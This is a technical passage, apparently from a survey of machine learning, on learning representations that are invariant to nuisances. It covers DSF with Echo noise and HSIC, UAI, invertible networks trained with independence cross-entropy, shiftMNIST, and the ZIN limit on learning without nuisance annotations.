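| digit and angle | nothing | 3.32α + 5.64 − 5.64λ |
| digit | digit and angle | 3.32α + 5.64 − 3.32λ − 3.32γ |
| nothing | digit and angle | 5.64 |

The intended split in the top row has the highest J whenever λ and γ are positive and λ is smaller than α. Jaiswal and colleagues fix α at 1 and choose λ and γ from the values 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They do not give the criterion for this choice in the main text. The criterion matters because the method is meant to work without annotations, and choosing the weights by the probe's score would require them.

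The table also shows why a decoder needs z_n. Without z_n, the second and third terms would combine into (1 − λ) I(z_p;x), and if λ is below 1, the objective would favour storing the whole image in z_p.

The first two terms are easy to maximize. The predictor's score gives a lower bound on I(z_p;y), as a probe's score does, and the decoder's score gives a lower bound on I(x;{z_p,z_n}). Training can safely raise these bounds because the true values are always at least as high. The last two terms must be minimized, and a lower bound is of little use for that, as the experience with adversaries showed.

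### Echo noise

An encoder can limit the information in z by adding noise. Earlier bottleneck methods drew the noise from a bell curve, which generally gave them only an upper bound on I(z;x). The bound is loose whenever the actual distribution of z differs from the fixed curve that the method compares it with. Brekelmans, Moyer and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise*, removed the gap by building the noise out of the data. Their encoder computes

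z = f(x) + S(x) ε

where the networks f and S supply a shift and a scaling. The noise ε consists of other inputs x⁰, x¹, x² and so on, drawn at random from the same data and passed through the same networks:

ε = f(x⁰) + S(x⁰) ( f(x¹) + S(x¹) ( f(x²) + … ) )

Because S shrinks whatever it multiplies, each further input contributes less to the noise. z and ε have the same distribution, because the noise is an endless chain of random inputs and z is the same kind of chain with the current input first. The information in z follows from this property in three steps.

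1. By definition, I(z;x) = H(z) − H(z|x).
2. For a given x, f(x) is a fixed shift, which leaves the entropy of the noise unchanged, and S(x) is a fixed scaling, which adds log|det S(x)| to it. So H(z|x) = H(ε) + E log|det S(x)|.
3. Since z and ε have the same distribution, H(z) = H(ε), and the two entropies cancel.

What remains, applied to the predictive part, is the formula that DSF uses:

I(z_p;x) = −E log|det S_p(x)|

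For example, let f(x) be +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the rest, and let S always be ½. The noise is then ±1 ± ½ ± ¼ and so on, which is spread evenly between −2 and 2. If f(x) is +1, z falls between 0 and 2, and if f(x) is −1, z falls between −2 and 0. So z reveals exactly which half the input came from, which is 1 bit of information and matches −log₂ ½.

In practice S is diagonal, with one scaling factor s_j for each number in z, and the formula becomes a sum with one term per factor. The formula is exact only if the entropies in the third step are finite. For example, if f and S were both constant, z would be the same for every input and carry no information, but the formula would still give a positive value.

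The infinite sum must also be truncated, so Brekelmans and colleagues use only the echoes from the other examples in the training batch. With 99 echoes, they calculate that every s_j must stay below 0.8359 for the omitted remainder to be negligible. Each number in z then carries at least 0.26 bits, and the 32 numbers in their own image experiments carry at least 8.3 bits, which is more than the digit and the angle need together. Jaiswal and colleagues write that their constraint guarantees invariance at the optimum, but a minimum this large would void the guarantee. Achille and Soatto's bound would allow 8.3 − 3.32, or about 5 bits, of nuisance information, which is more than the angle's 2.32 bits. Larger batches or a shorter z_p would lower the minimum. The main text on DSF states that the batch limits the number of echoes but gives neither the batch size nor the length of z_p.

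Models with Echo noise compressed images slightly better than models with Gaussian noise. On black-and-white MNIST, Brekelmans and colleagues report a bound on the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 88.8 with Echo noise and 89.8 with a standard variational autoencoder. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the bounds were 114.6 and 117.0, and on Fashion-MNIST they were nearly equal.

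### Independence through compression

The remaining term, I(z_p;z_n), is harder to compute. Jaiswal and colleagues' first solution is to rewrite it in terms of quantities they can already handle.

1. The chain rule splits what z_p tells about x and z_n together in two ways: I(z_p;x) + I(z_p;z_n|x) = I(z_p;z_n) + I(z_p;x|z_n).
2. To someone who already knows x, each part contains only its own noise, so I(z_p;z_n|x) is zero and drops out.
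3. By the chain rule again, I(z_p;x|z_n) is what both parts together tell about x minus what z_n tells alone: I(x;{z_p,z_n}) − I(z_n;x).

Together these give

I(z_p;z_n) = I(x;z_p) + I(x;z_n) − I(x;{z_p,z_n})

The overlap is the information in each part, added together, minus the information in the two parts jointly. In the third row of the table above, it is 3.32 + 5.64 − 5.64 = 3.32 bits, which is the digit that both parts hold. Jaiswal and colleagues justify the second step by noting that both parts depend only on x. This is sufficient if the noise in one part is independent of the noise in the other. If two Echo chains used the same other images in the same order, they would share their noise and the step would fail.

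Substituting the overlap into J gives

J = α I(z_p;y) + (1+γ) I(x;{z_p,z_n}) − (λ+γ) I(z_p;x) − γ I(z_n;x)

This version, DSF-C, puts Echo noise on both parts and maximises

α E log p(y|z_p) + (1+γ) E log p(x|z_p,z_n) + (λ+γ) E log|det S_p(x)| + γ E log|det S_n(x)|

DSF-C thus makes z_p and z_n independent by compressing both, z_p more strongly, while keeping enough information for the decoder to rebuild the image. The decoder's score is a lower bound on the information in the pair, and it is subtracted when calculating the overlap. DSF-C therefore uses an upper bound on the overlap, which is appropriate for a quantity that training should reduce. If the decoder is poor, DSF-C overestimates the overlap.

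### Independence through a kernel measure

The second solution, DSF-H, compresses only z_p and replaces the charge on I(z_p;z_n) with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC):

α E log p(y|z_p) + E log p(x|z_p,z_n) + λ E log|det S_p(x)| − γ HSIC(z_p,z_n)

HSIC compares similarities. A kernel is a function that measures how alike two points are. The common Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In a batch of N images, let k_ij be the similarity of images i and j in z_p, and h_ij their similarity in z_n. The estimate of HSIC is

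(1/N²) Σ k_ij h_ij + (1/N⁴) Σ k_ij h_qr − (2/N³) Σ k_ij h_iq

where each sum runs over all values of its indices. The result is large if images that are alike in z_p also tend to be alike in z_n. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the two parts are independent. HSIC therefore also responds when z_p affects only the spread of z_n, which UAI's squared-error adversaries can miss. It needs no opponent either, so nothing can lag behind the encoder.

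The DSF paper prints a plus sign before the third sum, most likely a misprint. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018), which the DSF paper cites for the estimator, has a minus sign there, as does *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues). The minus is correct. If z_n is the same for every image, every h_ij equals 1, and each of the three averages equals the average similarity in z_p. The terms then cancel with the minus sign, as they should when z_n carries no information. With the plus sign, they add up to four times the average similarity, and the encoder could lower the penalty just by spreading z_p out.

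Lopez and colleagues had used HSIC to make a representation independent of a recorded nuisance. They proved that the maximum mean discrepancy penalty in the VFAE is a special case of HSIC for nuisances with a few discrete values. HSIC also handles continuous nuisances, such as the exact direction of a lamp. DSF-H replaces the recorded nuisance with z_n, so it doesn't need nuisance annotations.

However, HSIC does not measure information in bits, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that mutual information is not a monotonic function of it. The proof takes two pairs of variables with different mutual information and scales one variable in each pair until both pairs have the same HSIC. Scaling does not change the mutual information. If the kernel width is fixed, an encoder could likewise scale z_n to lower the penalty without reducing the information the two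 parts share.

### UAI as a relaxation

Jaiswal and colleagues show that UAI approximates the same objective. They replace I(z_p;x) with I(z_p;z_n) + I(z_p;x|z_n), which follows from the first two steps of the derivation above. This turns J into

J = α I(z_p;y) + I(z_n;x) + (1−λ) I(z_p;x|z_n) − (λ+γ) I(z_p;z_n)

In this form, the objective gives full weight to the information z_n carries about the image and reduces the weight on information that only z_p adds by a fraction λ. Dropout in UAI has a similar effect because the decoder receives a noisy copy of z_p and so loses a fraction of the information that only z_p provides. If that fraction equals λ, the two objectives have the same value except for the adjustable weight on I(z_p;z_n).

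The match holds for one encoder at a time, because the fraction in UAI depends on how the encoder stores its information, while λ in DSF is a constant set before training. If dropout deletes each number half of the time and z_p stores the angle in a single number, the decoder loses the angle half of the time. If z_p stores ten copies, the decoder loses the angle only about once in a thousand times, and the discount almost vanishes. Echo noise would penalize each of the ten numbers separately.

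UAI is a relaxation because it limits the information in z_p only indirectly, and the encoder can loosen the limit. Jaiswal and colleagues say the derivation demonstrates that DSF is superior. The derivation gives a reason to expect better results from DSF, but it doesn't show how often UAI's encoders store such copies, so the evidence that DSF is better has to come from the experiments.

### Results on digits, faces and chairs

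Jaiswal and colleagues tested DSF on the rotated digits, the digits with altered strokes and the chairs that they had used for UAI. They added face photographs of 264 people from Multi-PIE, in five poses and four kinds of lighting. The target is the person, and pose and lighting are nuisances. They also trained DSF-E, a reduced version with no z_n and no decoder, which maximises α I(z_p;y) − λ I(z_p;x). This is an information bottleneck with Echo noise.

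The table gives accuracies. Those for ordinary training come from the earlier work on UAI. In the probe rows, the ideal accuracy is the chance level, given in brackets.

| Test | Ordinary training | UAI | DSF-E | DSF-C | DSF-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, training angles | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Digit, ±55° | 0.826 | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.873 |
| Digit, ±65° | 0.674 | 0.696 | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.732 |
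| Probe for the angle (0.20) | 0.586 | 0.338 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Digit, thinner strokes | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.891 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Digit, slightly thicker | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.966 | 0.970 |
| Digit, thicker | 0.847 | 0.874 | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.892 |
| Digit, much thicker | 0.534 | 0.606 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.610 |
| Person, Multi-PIE | – | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Probe for lighting (0.25) | – | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
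| Probe for pose (0.20) | – | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chair type | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Probe for chair direction (0.25) | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

DSF-H has the highest or tied-highest accuracy in every test of target prediction, and all three versions reduce every probe's accuracy to chance. The largest improvement is on the chairs, where DSF-H makes fewer than half as many errors as UAI. On the thickest strokes, its accuracy is only 0.004 higher.

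The Multi-PIE results are the best argument for a method that needs no nuisance annotations. Jaiswal and colleagues trained each method that uses annotations twice, once with lighting annotations and once with pose annotations. Given the pose, the VFAE lowered the pose probe's score to 0.29 but left the lighting probe's at 0.80. Given the lighting, it lowered the lighting probe's score to 0.41 and left the pose probe's at 0.65. CAI left both scores at 0.98 or higher with either annotation. A single DSF model, trained without either annotation, removed both nuisances as far as the probes could detect.

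The digit experiment also shows that a good probe result at the training angles does not guarantee good accuracy at other angles. At the training angles, the probe detects no information about the angle in DSF-H's z_p, and digit accuracy is 0.981. At ±65°, accuracy falls to 0.732. The probe tested only the five training angles, and an encoder that maps a seven to the same z_p at those angles may map it to a different z_p at an unseen angle.

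### What the second part adds

DSF-E has no separate representation for the nuisances, yet its probe results match the full method's. These tests therefore suggest that compression alone produces the invariance, without z_n or the decoder.

Compression also accounts for more than half of the gain in accuracy in every comparison. At ±65°, DSF-H is 5.8 points more accurate than ordinary training, and DSF-E alone gains 3.3 of those points. DSF-E gains 3.9 of 4.7 points at ±55°, 17 of 21 on the chairs, and 7.4 of 7.6 on the thickest strokes. These comparisons mix results from different papers, so the exact shares are uncertain.

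The second part adds the remaining 2.5 points at ±65° and 4 points each on the faces and chairs. The theory of the bottleneck doesn't predict this gain, because if DSF-E found the ideal z_p, with everything about the target and nothing else, adding z_n could not improve it. The gain must therefore come from the difficulty of finding that z_p with a real network and limited data.

Jaiswal and colleagues argue that a separate place for nuisances helps the encoder tell the factors apart, so compression discards less of what predicts the target. Another possibility is that reconstruction is a useful extra task, since a network that must rebuild a chair may learn more about its shape whether or not the two parts are independent. Testing a version with the decoder but with γ set to zero would distinguish these explanations, but the main text doesn't report this test. DSF-H does beat DSF-C by 0.8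 points at ±65° and by 2 points on the faces and chairs, so how independence is enforced seems to have some effect.

A researcher without a list of nuisances could also inspect the second part, z_n, to see what information the network had separated from z_p, a use that accuracy does not measure. In Jaiswal and colleagues' two-dimensional plots, the points for z_n form clusters by angle, lighting, pose or chair direction, and the points for z_p do not. DSF-E does not allow this inspection because it discards the nuisance information.

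### What a probe at chance leaves open

All five angles are equally common, so, unlike with the German credit records, any information in z_p about the angle would raise the best possible classifier's accuracy above 20%. But Jaiswal and colleagues' two-layer probe may be much less accurate than that classifier.

The reported figures raise some doubt about how well the probe trained. Over five runs with DSF-H, its average accuracy was 0.200, with a standard deviation that rounds to 0.000. The accuracy of guesses unrelated to the angle would vary more, by about 0.002 even on 50,000 images. A probe that gives the same answer for every image would produce such a steady score, which can happen when there is nothing to learn or when training fails.

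Echo noise could cause such a failure. The noise is made from the encoder's own outputs, so it shrinks when f shrinks. A number that varies between −0.001 and 0.001 can then carry as many bits as one that varies between −1 and 1, but a small network may learn nothing from it without rescaling. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity in a different kind of model. Nuisance variables often could not be decoded from that model's representation even when it had room for them, either because they had collapsed or because they were encoded in a highly nonlinear form. Testing probes of several sizes on rescaled inputs would make the DSF result more convincing.

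### Nuisances that predict the target

The experiments test DSF on new values of the nuisance, such as digits at new angles and chairs seen from new directions, but the nuisance is independent of the target in both training and test data. None of these benchmarks contains a spurious correlation, so good results on them are not evidence that DSF could handle one, for example by recognising a cow in the snow.

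Jaiswal and colleagues write that methods without annotations cannot remove biased information, since there is "no way to tell whether a predictive factor is biased". For factors such as race and gender that are correlated with the target, they recommend methods that use annotations.

In the earlier example, 95% of the cows and penguins are on their usual ground. If the photograph shows the animal clearly, the best solution stores the animal in z_p and stores in z_n whether the ground is the usual one for that animal. The information in z_n is then independent of the animal, and the decoder can still reconstruct the ground from z_p and z_n together. If z_p held the ground instead, J would be lower by 0.29α, because the ground supplies only 0.71 of the 1 bit about the animal. DSF would therefore favor the right feature in this ideal case, but only because that feature is the better predictor,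 which also gives ordinary training a reason to favor it.

On Coloured MNIST the preference is reversed. Colour carries 0.39 bits about the target and the shape of the digit carries 0.19, while each takes one bit to store. When λ is low, z_p keeps both. As λ increases, z_p loses the shape before the colour, so no value of λ leaves only the shape.

The penalty for dependence between the two parts can also worsen separation when the true factors are dependent. Brekelmans and colleagues tested a related penalty, on dependence among all the numbers in z, using images of simple shapes that varied in size, position and rotation. When these factors were independent, the penalty raised a standard autoencoder's score for separating them from 0.65 to as much as 0.73. When the researchers removed some combinations of factors from the data, which made the factors dependent, a strong penalty lowered the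 score from 0.60 to 0.53.

### Later work on split representations

In *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors*, Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed (2022) argued that independence between z_p and z_n is not enough to produce the right split. Suppose that z_p and z_n are single numbers, independent and with the same bell-curve distribution. Rotating their plane gives two new numbers that are also independent, but each mixes the old ones. An encoder could therefore satisfy the independence condition with digit and angle mixed together in both parts. This is true of independence alone, but DSF also requires z_p to predict the target and penalizes any additional information it carries. If the nuisance is independent of the target, this rules out the mixture, at least in theory.

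Zhu and colleagues add outside information in the form of paired images. Their method learns how many factors differ between the two images of a pair, but not which ones. It exchanges the numbers in z_n that appear unchanged between the two images and requires the reconstructions to stay the same. They tested it on digits with background colours absent from training:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
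|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.12% | 66.17% |
| UAI | 94.74% | 74.25% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 97.96% | 90.43% |

On two other datasets, where the task was to recognise an object's shape in new colours, UAI did worse than ordinary training on both measures, so its advantage did not extend to every dataset with an independent nuisance. Zhu and colleagues did not include DSF in the comparison. In their datasets too, the test colours are new but not correlated with the target.

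*SplitJEPA*, which learns from pairs without a decoder, shuffled the pairs to test how much the separation depends on the pairing. This destroyed the separation between the two parts of the representation, although the representation as a whole contained as much information as before.

Other recent methods can be trained without pairs or a decoder. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, keep a single representation and penalise variation within a class along the directions that distinguish the classes. Nuisance variation can then move to other directions, where it need not affect the last layer's output. They trained networks to recognise eight types of blood cell and tested them on images with 11 kinds of corruption, such as blur. The penalty raised average accuracy on these images from 57.93% to 61.03%, with little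 change on clean images. Deleting the main directions in which corruption moved the representation could raise accuracy further. Finding those directions required clean and corrupted copies of the same images, so this step depends on knowing the nuisance.

*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the recent method most similar to DSF-H. It predicts from z_p alone, and penalises HSIC(x,z_p) to compress z_p and HSIC(y,z_n) to keep the target out of z_n. In one test, the task was to classify the left digit in an image of two digits side by side. Miklautz and colleagues then altered the pixels of the right digit in the way most likely to cause errors. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 96.86% to 31.76%, while H-SPLID's fell from 97.14% to 87.46%, although H-SPLID was given no annotation of which side was irrelevant.

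H-SPLID decides which numbers belong in z_p by a rule that is simple enough to apply by hand. For each number in the representation it computes

β = λ_n V / (λ_s W + λ_n V)

where V is the number's total variance, W is its variance within classes, and λ_s and λ_n are weights. Numbers with β above 0.5 go to z_p. Suppose that λ_s is twice λ_n. A number that records an independent nuisance, such as the angle of a digit, varies as much within a class as overall, so β is 0.33 and the number goes to z_n. A number that records the ground behind the cows and penguins, as +1 for grass and −1 for snow, has a total variance of 1 but a variance of only 0.19 within each class. Its β is 0.72, and the rule puts the grass in z_p with the animal.

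## Invertible networks that keep label information out of the nuisance part

A network that can tell cows from penguins by the ground alone may never put the animal's shape in the predictive part, z_p. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent this by removing information about the target from the nuisance part, so that z_p has to hold all of it. Their method uses the targets but no nuisance annotations. UAI and DSF instead remove nuisances from z_p.

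### Joining one image's scores to another's remainder

An ordinary network loses information from layer to layer. Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network, whose exact input can be recovered from its output. A standard invertible layer splits its input into halves a and b and outputs a unchanged, along with b + g(a), where g is a small network. For any g, subtracting g(a) from the second output restores b.

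An invertible network outputs as many numbers as it receives. For a digit image of 784 pixels, ten of the outputs can serve as the class scores, z_p, and the largest score gives the prediction. The other 774 form the remainder, z_n, which is not used in the prediction. The two parts together determine the image, so I(y;x) = I(y;z_p,z_n). Any information about the digit that the scores lack can therefore be recovered by combining them with the remainder.

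This makes a simple test possible.

1. Run image A forwards and keep its scores.
2. Run image B forwards and keep its remainder.
3. Join the two and run the network backwards to get a new image.

The new image has exactly A's scores, so the network predicts the same class for it as for A, with the same confidence. With ordinary training, the new image looked like B. If the scores captured everything about the class, it would have shown A's class in B's style. On both MNIST and ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, Jacobsen and colleagues could change the class content of almost any image without changing the activations behind the prediction. They call this excessive invariance. It is the reverse of the better-known adversarial example, in which a tiny change to the image changes the network's prediction but not the correct class.

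Later work found the same failure in networks that are not invertible. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, moved a photograph towards one of another class in small steps. From each step they removed the component along the gradient of the loss, which changes the network's confidence most. A ResNet-50 still classified the result as a goose with very high confidence, although people would see a Scottish terrier. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's activations matched those for a natural image. For all ten vision networks in the main tests, when they matched a late layer, people sorting the resulting images into 16 categories did little better than chance.

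Much of this invariance is specific to the individual network. Other networks generally failed to recognise the images that Feather and colleagues made from a standard ResNet-50. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that matching several networks at once can produce recognisable images. It is less clear how much this invariance matters for ordinary distribution shifts. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation across their vision networks between how recognisable the matched images were and how well the network handled unusual pictures such as line drawings.

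Training against adversarial examples can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen and others, 2019) found that classifiers trained to ignore all pixel changes below a size limit were more vulnerable to changes that alter the right answer. Some changes below that limit turn one digit into another. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a digit classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 87% under changes within the limit, but its agreement with human judgement fell to 60% on images altered within that limit.

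### Why one sufficient feature is enough for cross-entropy

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right class. Lowering it raises a lower bound on I(z_p;y), which cannot exceed H(y). Suppose that, in a training set of handwritten digits, each of the ten digits has its own background texture. The texture alone then supplies all 3.32 bits of H(y), and so does the shape. Once the scores reflect the texture, adding the shape cannot increase I(z_p;y).

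The training signal also disappears as p, the probability the classifier assigns to the right class, approaches 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score is p − 1, which is −0.01 when p is 0.99. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) measured this decline in a classifier of toxic online comments. The gradient from comments that fit the spurious correlation soon vanished, while the gradient from the exceptions started high and then decayed as well.

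Cross-entropy can favour the spurious feature even when the real one is the better predictor. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a linear example in which one input always equals the target, another agrees with it 90% of the time but is ten times larger, and 298 more are noise. A model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but its accuracy was below 40% on new data in which the large input agreed with the target only 10% of the time. The large input needs only a small weight, and the model could fit the training examples where that input was wrong by memorising their noise.

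### The independence cross-entropy loss

Jacobsen and colleagues add a second classifier, D, which tries to predict the target from the remainder. The network F and the classifier D then compete over the independence cross-entropy loss:

min over F, max over D: −E[log p(y|z_p)] + E[log D(y|z_n)]

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the scores. The second term rises as D gets better at predicting the target from z_n, so D is trained to increase it and F to reduce it. Jacobsen and colleagues also add a likelihood term, which pushes the values in z_n towards independent normal distributions and makes training more stable.

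This is the same competition as in CAI, except that the adversary takes z_n as input instead of z_p and predicts the target instead of the nuisance. *Adversarial Information Factorization* (2017) and *Disentangling Latent Space for VAE by Label Relevant/Irrelevant Dimensions* (2018) had already used adversaries to remove target information from one part of an autoencoder's representation. An autoencoder can defeat such an adversary by discarding the information, which makes reconstruction somewhat worse, but an invertible network has to keep the information somewhere in its representation.

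### What the theorem on distribution shift guarantees

Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the scores stay informative when the data change. Write I for information in the training data and I′ for information after the shift. The theorem supposes that training has succeeded completely, so that I(y;z_n) = 0, and makes two assumptions about the shift:

- The remainder does not become more informative about the target: I′(y;z_n) ≤ I(y;z_n).
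- The scores are no more informative to someone who knows the remainder than they are alone: I′(y;z_p|z_n) ≤ I′(y;z_p).

The proof is short.

1. The network is invertible, so I′(y;x) = I′(y;z_p,z_n).
2. By the chain rule, this equals I′(y;z_n) + I′(y;z_p|z_n).
3. The first of these terms is zero, because it was zero in training and has not grown. The second is at most I′(y;z_p).
4. So I′(y;x) ≤ I′(y;z_p). The scores cannot hold more about the target than the image does, so the two are equal.

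The published theorem uses I(y;x), the information in the training images, instead of I′(y;x), but the proof does not support that version. If the training images contain a code that reveals the digit and the new images do not, an illegible digit in a new image is ambiguous, and no network can recover the missing information.

The assumption about combining the two parts excludes a real possibility. In the textured digits, a network could put only the texture in z_p and store the difference between digit and texture, modulo 10, in z_n. The two always match in training, so the difference is always 0 and gives D no information about the label. Both terms of the loss are then as low as they can be, so the loss doesn't rule out this arrangement, even though the scores don't depend on the digit's shape. If the textures are random at test time, neither part alone carries any information about the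 digit, although together they determine it. If the test images have no texture and the network treats this as texture 0, the difference equals the digit itself, which violates the other assumption.

Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the scores contain the information about the digit, not that the network classifies it correctly. Suppose that each class's score is 1 if the shape matches that class, plus 2 if the texture does. In training, the shape and texture always match the same class, so the network is always right. With random textures, the texture's class gets the largest score, and it matches the shape's class only one time in ten. The digit can still be determined from the scores, because the shape's class has the second-largest score whenever the two classes differ, but the network's fixed rule of choosing the largest score does not recover it.

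*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) used invertible encoders to show that the amount of information in a representation does not determine how well a linear classifier can use it. A linear classifier recognised digits from the raw pixels of their top halves with about 85% accuracy. A linear classifier on the encoder's output did better or worse than this depending on how the researchers trained the encoder, even though the output always contained the same information as the pixels.

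### The shiftMNIST experiments

Jacobsen and colleagues built two versions of MNIST, called shiftMNIST, in which an added feature identifies the digit perfectly during training. One version adds a binary code for the digit and removes it at test time. The other gives each digit its own background texture and assigns textures at random at test time. The table shows error rates on the shifted test images for the same invertible network trained with each loss, where guessing would give 90%.

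| Shift at test time | Cross-entropy | Independence cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Code removed | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| Texture randomised | 73.71% | 59.99% |

The new loss reduces errors by about two-fifths for the code and about one-fifth for the texture. The 38% improvement that Jacobsen and colleagues highlight is relative to a ResNet trained on cross-entropy, so it includes the effects of both the loss and the architecture.

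The theorem cannot explain these gains because its premise did not hold after training. After training with the new loss, a classifier predicting the digit from z_n was still wrong only 27.70% of the time. By Fano's inequality, z_n therefore held at least 1.6 of the 3.32 bits of information about the digit. The loss moved some of the information about the digit into the scores, but how much of it the prediction used has to be measured.

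Shen, Li and Liu (2019), in *Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow*, repeated the texture experiment with a small convolutional network. They rewarded high mutual information between neighbouring layers, so that the network would lose less along the way without having to be invertible. Each network gives one answer per image, which they compared with both the digit and the texture:

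| Training | Matches digit | Matches texture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.44% | 95.07% |
| Information flow, chosen by digit accuracy | 54.54% | 40.41% |
| Information flow, chosen by texture accuracy | 31.78% | 69.00% |

The lower two rows come from the same method, but Shen and colleagues selected the version of the network by digit accuracy in one and by texture accuracy in the other, using validation images with random textures. Selecting by digit accuracy beats the 40.01% that Jacobsen and colleagues' loss achieved, and selecting by texture accuracy falls short of it. The information about which feature matters therefore comes from the selection, not from the training images.

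Shen and colleagues argue that a network that learns both features equally should score around 50%, since it has no information about whether the task is to recognise digits or textures. The exact figure is 55%, because a random texture matches the digit in one image in ten. A method without outside information can exceed this only if it happens to favour the digit's shape.

### Using the real feature once the network has it

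Independence cross-entropy treats a spurious feature as information about the target. In the photographs of cows and penguins, the ground predicts the animal, so the loss penalises the network if the ground can be decoded from z_n. The loss therefore favours encoding the ground in z_p alongside the animal, and the network becomes more robust only if its prediction then relies on the animal.

To learn every feature, Li and colleagues instead trained a generative classifier, which models how images of each class look, p(x|y), and chooses the class under which a new image is most probable. Such a model cannot learn only the background, because it has to model the whole image. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. Both networks were trained from scratch, and neither was tuned on the worst group.

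Modelling the whole input is not enough. On the online comments, Li and colleagues trained a text network to predict both a comment's words and whether it was toxic, but did not give it the toxicity label before the words. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, against 35.7% for a network trained only to predict the label. The generative classifier, which is given the label first, reached 61.4%, though its average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%.

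Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to a preference for features that vary little within a class. In a simplified setting with one real feature, one spurious feature and many noisy ones, a linear generative classifier gave almost no weight to the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples. When they made the real feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both the original and the shifted data.

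*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) also leaves the spurious feature in the representation, but it assumes that the dimensions most strongly correlated with the target hold the spurious features, and makes the classifier least sensitive to them. The generative classifier does nearly the opposite, relying on the most consistent feature. That suits Waterbirds, where the real feature is the better predictor, while the assumption in *Shortcut Invariance* suits Coloured MNIST, where the spurious feature predicts better.

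Fitting a new readout to data from outside the training set can determine which features to use. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments in which an ensemble of networks performed substantially better out of distribution when researchers fitted a linear probe to its features for a related task. Fitting the probe requires examples from that task, which provide the evidence for choosing among the features.

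## Coloured digits and the limit on learning without nuisance annotations

When two features both predict the target, the training examples alone do not show which will keep predicting it. The methods described so far choose between them using an assumption or data from elsewhere. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that every method needs one or the other. They start from Coloured MNIST and a second dataset, MCOLOR, which swaps the roles of shape and colour.

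### Two processes behind the same data

Reduce each image to two binary features, shape (a low or a high digit) and colour (green or red), each coded 0 or 1 like the target. The target is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Shape matches it in 75% of images and colour in 85%, and for a given target the two features err independently:

| Shape | Colour | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Matches target | Matches target | 63.75% |
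| Matches target | Does not match | 11.25% |
| Does not match | Matches target | 21.25% |
| Does not match | Does not match | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce these shares. In Coloured MNIST, the target is a noisy copy of the shape, and the colour is a noisy copy of the target, with an error rate that depends on the environment. MCOLOR swaps the roles of shape and colour.

| Dataset | Shape matches target, by environment | Colour matches target, by environment |
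|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| MCOLOR | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

Anyone who keeps the environments separate can see which feature has a stable relation to the target. Pooling the environments in equal parts hides the difference between the two processes, because both then give exactly the four shares in the first table. More images would only make the estimates of those shares more precise.

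### What a bottleneck keeps

In the pooled data, shape carries 0.189 bits of information about the target and colour carries 0.390. Together they carry 0.489 bits, which is less than the sum because their information partly overlaps. A classifier that uses both features can multiply the odds each one gives. A shape of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1 that the target is 1, and a colour of 1 gives odds of 5.67 to 1.

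| Shape | Colour | Odds that the target is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 17 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

All four odds differ, so merging any two combinations loses information about the target, and a sufficient representation must keep both features. A tighter bottleneck, such as DSF's, discards shape first. A noisy encoder can also keep a blend of the two, but the bottleneck groups images by their odds, and when shape and colour disagree, the odds favour the label that colour indicates. The pooled data are the same for both datasets, so the bottleneck keeps colour over shape in each, which is correct for MCOLOR but not for Coloured MNIST.

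The guarantee of Achille and Soatto does not apply to either dataset, because the nuisance is correlated with the target, and even the smallest sufficient representation contains the whole bit of nuisance information. Achille and Soatto also prove that any input can be written as a function of the target and some nuisance independent of it. For the coloured digits, one such nuisance records whether the shape matches the target and whether the colour does. Their bound holds for this nuisance, but limiting information about whether the colour matches does not limit information about the colour itself.

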